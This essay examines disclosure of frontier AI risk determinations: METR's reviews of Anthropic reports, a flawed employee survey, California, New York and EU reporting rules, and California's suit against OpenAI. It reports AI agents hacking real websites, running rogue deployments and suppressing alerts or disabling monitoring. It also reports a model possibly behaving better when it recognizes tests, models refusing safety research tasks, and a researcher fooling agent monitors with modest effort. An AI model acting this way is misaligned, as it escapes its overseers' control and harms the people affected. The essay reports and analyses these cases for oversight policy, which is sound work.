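METR accepted the intellectual property label overall for four of the five redacted passages, although one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It would have labeled the fifth "public safety and operational security". METR thought publishing any of the passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

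METR saw no harm from the loose label, but "commercially sensitive" is a much broader category than intellectual property. It could cover a bad test result that would put off customers. Readers can't tell from the public version which kind of secret a label covers, so they need a reviewer to check.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its main objections were to public arguments. It thought the model might recognize tests and behave better in them, which would weaken the evidence of good behavior. It also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do without supervision.

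Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and some of the answers changed the review.

| What METR asked about | What Anthropic told METR | How METR responded |
|---|---|---|
| Why Opus 4.6 refused fewer AI safety research tasks than earlier models | Some information about the cause, which METR did not publish | It dropped its objection |
| Whether the model writes out its reasoning when it decides to cheat | It generally does | It dropped its objection |
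| Whether training had rewarded seeking power | More results from a scan of the training tasks, which had failed to run on 4% of them | It downgraded its objection from significant to minor |
| How well the model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed | The experiments had flaws, and the model probably does worse than reported | It worried slightly less about this ability and slightly more about errors in Anthropic's other experiments |

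Readers have to trust METR's judgment that these answers were good enough. They also learned from METR, not from Anthropic's report, that one of the published results was unreliable. METR applied its four tests to the five redacted passages but did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other information it shared privately.

METR published one review of the draft it first received and another of Anthropic's revised version. In the second, it dropped two significant and six minor objections in response to Anthropic's changes. METR (2026) recommends the review of the first draft, so readers can see both the faults Anthropic corrected and those that remained.

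### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's most critical review concerned the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued, mainly from its survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher. METR had already objected in March that such a small survey would not reliably catch worrying new abilities. Anthropic shared the survey's questions for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and METR found further problems with them.

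The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 1% or at 40%, and a 40% chance would hardly support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

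The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that it would use the survey to rule the next capability level in or out. It also labeled the table with the crucial question as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Even so, five of the 16 gave worrying answers at first. Three thought the model would probably reach that level, and two thought it already had. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers but did not follow up with the eleven whose answers implied low risk. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic had wrongly counted this missing response as a no. METR saw no sign that the company had put strong pressure on the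 five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

This section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had never put in the report, including the survey itself. Leaving that evidence out was not a redaction, and Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any cuts in the section. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit the evidence. A company could therefore pass all four redaction tests by leaving awkward material out of the report. If the committee had never mentioned a time limit, for example, Larkfield would have none to redact. Anthropic also asks reviewers whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks. This partly addresses the problem, but reviewers can judge that only if they know what other information exists.

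METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. METR wrote that without this outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical.

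That evidence does not exist for a model the public never uses. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had such a model, called Model 2, and did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. A reviewer of such a model would have to rely much more on the company's own evidence.

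The review was also slow. METR sent Anthropic the final versions on April 27, about two months after the Risk Report came out. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review applied to.

### An assessment that METR wrote itself

In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR responded to arguments that the company had chosen to make. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR wrote its own assessment instead. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models internally. METR then assessed the models' abilities, their behavior and the companies' monitoring.

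METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The Hugging Face break-in two months later showed that the warning was well founded.

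METR also tested some of the companies' safeguards directly and learned things that no one could have learned from a redacted report. One of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic and, acting in place of a model, tried to get past the software that monitors agents for severe misbehavior. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Because current models have to reason in writing about hard tasks, METR thought they would find it very difficult to get past the monitors.

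METR still had to take the companies' word on some questions. It trusted the models' written reasoning partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. The pilot review gives some reason for caution about such statements.

METR's approach works better for internal models than a review tied to a release does, because METR can repeat it at regular intervals and include models that the company never plans to sell. METR asked its own questions and did not rule on each company's thresholds, so its approach does not replace a company's determination. It also covers only companies that agree to take part.

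### How far to trust the reviewer

A reviewer that depends on companies for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. It accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, which could reflect a wish to keep that access or could mean that the risks were low. METR's harsh assessment of the staff survey is evidence of independence, and the criticism does not seem to have damaged the relationship much, since Anthropic was still preparing material for METR in August. But METR has not yet had to tell a company that its model has crossed a threshold when the company believes it has not.

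Confidentiality terms are another weakness. Anthropic could check METR's reviews before publication to remove sensitive information, though it changed nothing in the pilot. During the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how the model's training had changed, and disclosed that it had done so. More worryingly, Anthropic had a general right to veto both 2026 reviews. METR described this as a feature of the pilot stage that it wanted to remove. A veto would be hard to reconcile with the current policy's promise to restrict reviewers only to protect confidential information.

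Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that the reviews were under way. If it had vetoed one, people would have noticed that a promised review never appeared. The veto could therefore have created only a shallow secret, meaning one that people know is being kept, and this would have given Anthropic a reason not to use it.

Confidentiality also makes it harder for a reviewer to check its own work. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased model, and they discuss it under a code name. This protects the company from leaks, but it means fewer of METR's experts can spot a mistake in the review.

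Reviewers who check a report's redactions also can't find problems that the company left out of the report. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on its platforms for human feedback. About 50,000 people, most of them vetted only by outside vendors, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models there. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. METR did not review the February Risk Report's sections on biological weapons, but even a perfect check of the redactions would have missed the problem because the report had not considered these platforms.

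Yet a reviewer's request can make a company search its own records more thoroughly. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its past tests and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that this search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. METR had reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February and March without knowing about the January incident, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

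Anthropic also tried using an AI model, Mythos 5, to review its August 2026 Risk Report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. Mythos 5 called the section it reviewed largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment when it could have described the incident more abstractly. Anthropic published the objection and left the redaction in place. A Claude model is not independent of Anthropic, as Mythos 5 itself pointed out. But it could check the draft for omissions against internal records, which METR could not do when it reviewed the February report.

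Anthropic disclosed a good deal in the August report that it could have kept private. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report moderately reassuring, assuming the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". An outside reviewer could have tested that assumption, but the Trust had not requested a review, and thezvi thought it should request one next time.

METR cannot force a company to hand over documents or make employees available for interviews. OpenAI could therefore ask METR to examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident, whereas the inspector general in the Carter Page case had access to the FBI's files. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the check does not cover whether Anthropic's conclusions were right.

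The companies' best reply is that voluntary access has already let outsiders see internal models, private surveys and unedited transcripts, and that they might share less if every answer could be used against them. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators. This requirement would stop a company from avoiding review, but the company could still choose a lenient evaluator or answer its questions narrowly unless the law also specified what the evaluator may see.

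Until then, a reviewer can at least publish what it asked for and whether it got an answer. METR did some of this in the pilot by publishing the full checklist without Anthropic's responses. Readers now know which assurances to ask other companies for, and can notice if one refuses.

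## Reports and determinations seen only by governments

METR sees a company's internal records only if the company agrees, but a government can require the company to produce them. California, New York and the European Union have adopted reporting rules for frontier models, and the US government has set a secret capability threshold. Much of what companies report under these rules goes only to officials. A confidential filing is still secret by Goitein's definition, but if it contains the relevant parts of the determination, it gives someone outside the company a chance to ask questions.

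### What California requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires far more damage, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the act without reaching one of OpenAI's thresholds.

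According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, each large developer must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This rule would cover a rewrite like the one Anthropic made shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, but probably not a new interpretation of existing wording. Larkfield could publish a threshold that mentions "many hardened systems", describe the committee that applies it, and decide what "many" means in an internal memo.

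Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that the company must post a report on a new frontier model before making it available to third parties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a large developer's report must also include the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, any involvement of outside evaluators, and the steps it took to follow its framework. Summaries are enough, and lawyers at ZwillGen note that a system card can serve as the report. The public therefore sees the outcome for a released model and a summary of the reasons.

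Developers don't have to publish anything about a particular model that stays inside the company. Instead, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on what the Legislature calls "another reasonable schedule". The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, according to Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation.

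Suppose SB 53 applied to Larkfield when its committee ruled on Heron on March 3 and the company began using the model the next day. If Larkfield files at the end of each quarter, officials would learn of the decision on March 31, after Heron had been in use for four weeks. They would learn of a ruling made in early January almost three months later. The act doesn't list what a summary must contain, so Larkfield might write only that it had assessed its internal models and found the risk low. Officials would then know the outcome but not that a restart counts as human help, and they might not learn Heron's name.

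The words "any assessment" leave another gap, because a company that never assesses a model's internal use has nothing to summarize. Skipping the assessment might violate the company's own framework, and therefore the law, but officials would have to notice that a summary was missing, which is hard if they don't know the model exists.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. The duty to justify redactions is firmer than Anthropic's promise to try to give a brief reason, and the retention rule means the original should still exist if a court asks for it. But no official has to compare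 the two versions. The rules also don't cover material that a company never put in the document, a problem METR ran into with Anthropic's staff survey.

Another provision, which could matter more for determinations, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A public claim that a model has "not crossed" a threshold could be such a statement. The act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so if the state sued Larkfield over Heron, the court might have to decide whether it was reasonable to count a restart as human help. The court would be the first body outside Larkfield with the power to reject the company's reading of the threshold.

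Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The exception is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

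A company could use the definition to justify either reporting an incident like the Hugging Face break-in or not reporting it. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were taking part in a hacking test, though the test wasn't designed to make them deceive OpenAI. It is unclear whether they deceived OpenAI or only evaded it, and whether the attack showed a materially increased risk or one the company already knew about.

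From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Readers can see from it whether incidents are becoming more common, but probably not which company misread its own rules. The report will not include the confidential summaries of internal risk.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies. If Norbury had to publish a crossing, for example, running its test would cost it $1 million on average. If skipping the test broke its framework and brought a certain $1 million penalty, Norbury would lose the same amount either way. If it had a 50% chance of avoiding the penalty, skipping would cost $500,000 on average, so it would skip the test. The state could change this by proving several violations, or by making the bad publicity cost more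 than the penalty.

### Employees who know

Employees are often the only people who can tell the government that a company never made a determination, or that its committee used a strange definition. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a protected employee for reporting a breach of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The protection also covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

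But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Larkfield's safety committee members would qualify, but the engineer who restarted Heron might not, even though she knows better than they do how much help it needed.

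She would have some protection, because an older California law covers any employee who tells a government agency about what she reasonably believes is a violation of law. But a debatable reading of "human help" may not break any law, and the wider protection for reporting a danger covers the committee members, not her. Neither law does much for someone who wants to tell the public directly. European Union law sometimes protects whistleblowers who go public if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent, and since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

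### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act is less strict and mostly follows California's. Large developers will publish frameworks and reports on released models and send summaries of internal risk to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

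RAISE takes effect in January 2027, so it has produced no reports yet. It differs from SB 53 in several ways. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of SB 53's 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. The new office can also make rules, so it could specify what a summary must contain without waiting for the legislature. The act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

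EU officials receive far more information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before putting one of the most capable models on the European market, a signatory normally gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how it reached its decision. It also includes evaluation results, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

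Sample outputs could let officials catch a mistake that they would miss in a summary. If Larkfield sent the record of a Heron attempt that included a restart, an official could ask how the committee had scored that attempt. The Code also calls for companies to define their risk tiers in measurable terms, which should make it harder to leave "many" undefined.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Each company first decides for itself whether publication is necessary, although the AI Office can disagree.

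| Part of a determination | California, and New York from 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| That the company made one | Public for released models; officials only for internal use | Officials, and the public if the company has to publish a summary |
| The outcome | The same | The same |
| The interpretation | Public as far as the framework states it; later readings can stay private | Officials get the definitions of the risk tiers; the public may get a summary |
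| The reasons | Public in summary for released models; officials may get a summary for internal use | Officials get a detailed justification; the public gets a high-level account at most |
| The evidence | Summaries of results | Officials get results and samples; the public gets little |
| Models the company never releases | Confidential summaries of the risk from internal use | Mostly not covered |

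In the last row, the American rules are stricter than the European ones, the reverse of the usual picture. The AI Act applies to models placed on the European market. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding text, excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that a model which writes the code for a company's commercial products is essential to them, though nobody seems to have tested the argument. So California may receive a thin summary that covers an unreleased model, while the EU receives no report on it at all.

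Europe's penalties are larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

No public enforcement action under SB 53 seems to have followed the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. California's first big case against a frontier developer over its safety practices came in November, under older laws.

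California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

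According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general's office.

Bonta's case is mainly about containment and honesty. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists the claims, and none depends on whether a model reached High or Critical, so Bonta can win without showing that Internal Model 1 crossed a threshold. He could argue that OpenAI knew the model was dangerous, whatever risk level the company assigned it.

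The question could still come up, because deciding whether OpenAI broke its internal policies requires knowing what they required, which under the Preparedness Framework depends partly on the model's rating. The state could demand any record of the Safety Advisory Group's discussion of Internal Model 1, and the absence of one would also be informative. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported in August that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the break-in, so relevant records should have survived.

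The public is less certain to see these documents. In California, documents filed as evidence are presumed public, and a judge needs specific reasons to seal them. Documents that the parties only exchange before trial usually stay under a protective order. OpenAI could also claim legal privilege for some documents, or settle before anything important enters the public record.

OpenAI's answers so far suggest that a subpoena doesn't guarantee much disclosure. Bonta alleges that the company responded with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI also told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right and count the same kind of event, the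 public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. These are one side's allegations, and some of the 80 may have been trivial, but OpenAI itself provided the larger number because an official had the power to ask for it.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI withheld details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If that is true, the state still can't tell whether it has heard about the worst incidents. Boone reported Bonta as saying that OpenAI found in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds much like the deception category in SB 53, but whether OpenAI had to report it depends on how much risk the behavior showed.

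The penalties are hard to predict. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled, and on that basis the defendants would owe $500 million for 100,000 misled customers. Bonta has also asked for OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and for an order to change its practices. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction.

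Four nonprofits filed a broader case four days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and describes incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The case could bring other companies' records into court. Neither case has yet produced a ruling on what a company must disclose about a threshold.

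### A secret federal threshold

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs federal agencies to decide for themselves which models have dangerous hacking capabilities. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the order's central instruction to build a "classified benchmarking process" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Once the agencies have set that threshold, a developer may not be able to read it, even if the developer's own model crosses it.

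WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, lists the responsible officials as the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security. The secretary of War acts through the director of the NSA, and the secretary of Homeland Security through the director of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The NSA has the central role. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that it would define the covered models after consulting other agencies, and that the order didn't say how. The NSA, which once benefited from a secret interpretation of the word "relevant", now helps to write a secret threshold from the start.

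Companies take part voluntarily. They can ask whether a model under development is covered and then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this window comes before the company releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the window applies to a model that a company never plans to release. The order's threshold doesn't concern biological weapons or automated AI research.

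The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. On August 3, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they had met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would begin to use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the framework was still unpublished, as did Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13. Nothing suggests that it had been published by early December.

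Although the framework is voluntary, its secret threshold probably works more like a rule than like advice, so it may count as secret law. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so on paper a company can ignore it, but Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing. This summer the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, as De Mooy (2026) recounts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. A company that has watched this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline a review.

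De Mooy also relays a report that, days after the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. The center, part of the Commerce Department, had been the main federal source of public test results, such as its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic never guaranteed publication, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so the administration may not have broken a promise. But outsiders lost one of their few sources of assessments that companies did not write themselves.

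### How much needs to be classified

The government has good reasons to classify some of this. As with companies' own tests, publication could expose unfixed flaws or spoil the questions, and it would reveal which attacks the NSA can recognize. A company that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. Londoño (2026), who criticizes the framework in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees that evaluations shouldn't give attackers useful information.

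None of these reasons for secrecy applies to the whole framework. De Mooy compares it to export controls, where the government has long published technical limits, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA's director decides. Londoño would add the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria.

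The comparison is imperfect because nobody can count hacking ability the way they can count the bits in an encryption key. The obvious public number is the computing power used in training, but the amount needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations needs about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the next year and falls below a limit of 10²⁶ with the same abilities. De Mooy acknowledges this and would use such a number only as a screen, followed by classified tests. Developers would then know when to expect a review, and the government would not have to reveal how it tests.

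She also proposes a time limit on reviews, with release as the default when it runs out. A restricted developer would get written reasons and an appeal. The public would get yearly statistics and a prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. Judging by the FBI's search figures, yearly statistics alone would probably achieve little, but a notice with a stated reason would give reporters and Congress something specific to ask about.

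Londoño's best argument is that if nobody knows the test, an approval can't reassure anyone and a refusal may look like politics. He also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable if the government approved its model anyway. Companies may well advertise that they passed. That would resemble officials citing an OLC opinion they refuse to release, and customers would learn even less from it than from a company's own statement that a threshold was "not crossed", because they couldn't read the threshold either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to relying entirely on "institutional faith".

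The Congressional Research Service also warns that storing sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. A freedom-of-information request probably wouldn't get the framework released, even if agencies treat it as working law, because classified records are exempt.

### What Congress might change

Congress has several AI bills before it but has passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the newsletter Transformer on December 4, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

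The US proposals differ in how much officials would see. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released any advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies. They could learn about models that a company never meant to sell, which would address a problem that even the EU leaves open. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, long enough for several generations of models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

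Giving officials more power wouldn't necessarily give the public more information. A regulator that approved models in private would interpret words such as "many" and "hardened" for itself, and it could keep those interpretations secret, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) did with its interpretation of "relevant". To prevent this, a bill would have to require the regulator to publish its interpretations, preferably before applying them.

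Other proposals are narrower. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, another draft, as an attempt to add transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident. That would be useful after another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but it wouldn't address a company's mistaken determination that a model hadn't crossed a risk threshold if the mistake hadn't yet caused an incident.

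### Reporting internal deployments

Well before the break-in, researchers had proposed earlier reporting. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that testing a model just before release is too late, because by then someone may have stolen it or staff may have misused it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research, recommended that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment, set up a board to oversee it, and share important information about it with selected government agencies.

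The hard part is deciding when a report is due, because a model has no launch day inside a company. A few researchers try it, then it writes some code, and within weeks thousands of copies may be running. SB 53 refers to extensive internal use but does not define "extensive". A trigger based on how many employees use a model would have missed Internal Model 1, which few employees used but which ran in a group of more than a thousand agents. A trigger based on how many copies run at once, or on what systems they can reach, would probably work better.

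Companies could fairly object that publishing such reports immediately would help rivals and thieves. Reporting to officials on the first day of serious use and publishing a version some months later would meet most of that objection. The first report could be short. For Heron, it might give the date, the tasks, the committee's verdict, and how the committee interpreted "many" and "human help". An official could then ask how many restarts there had been.
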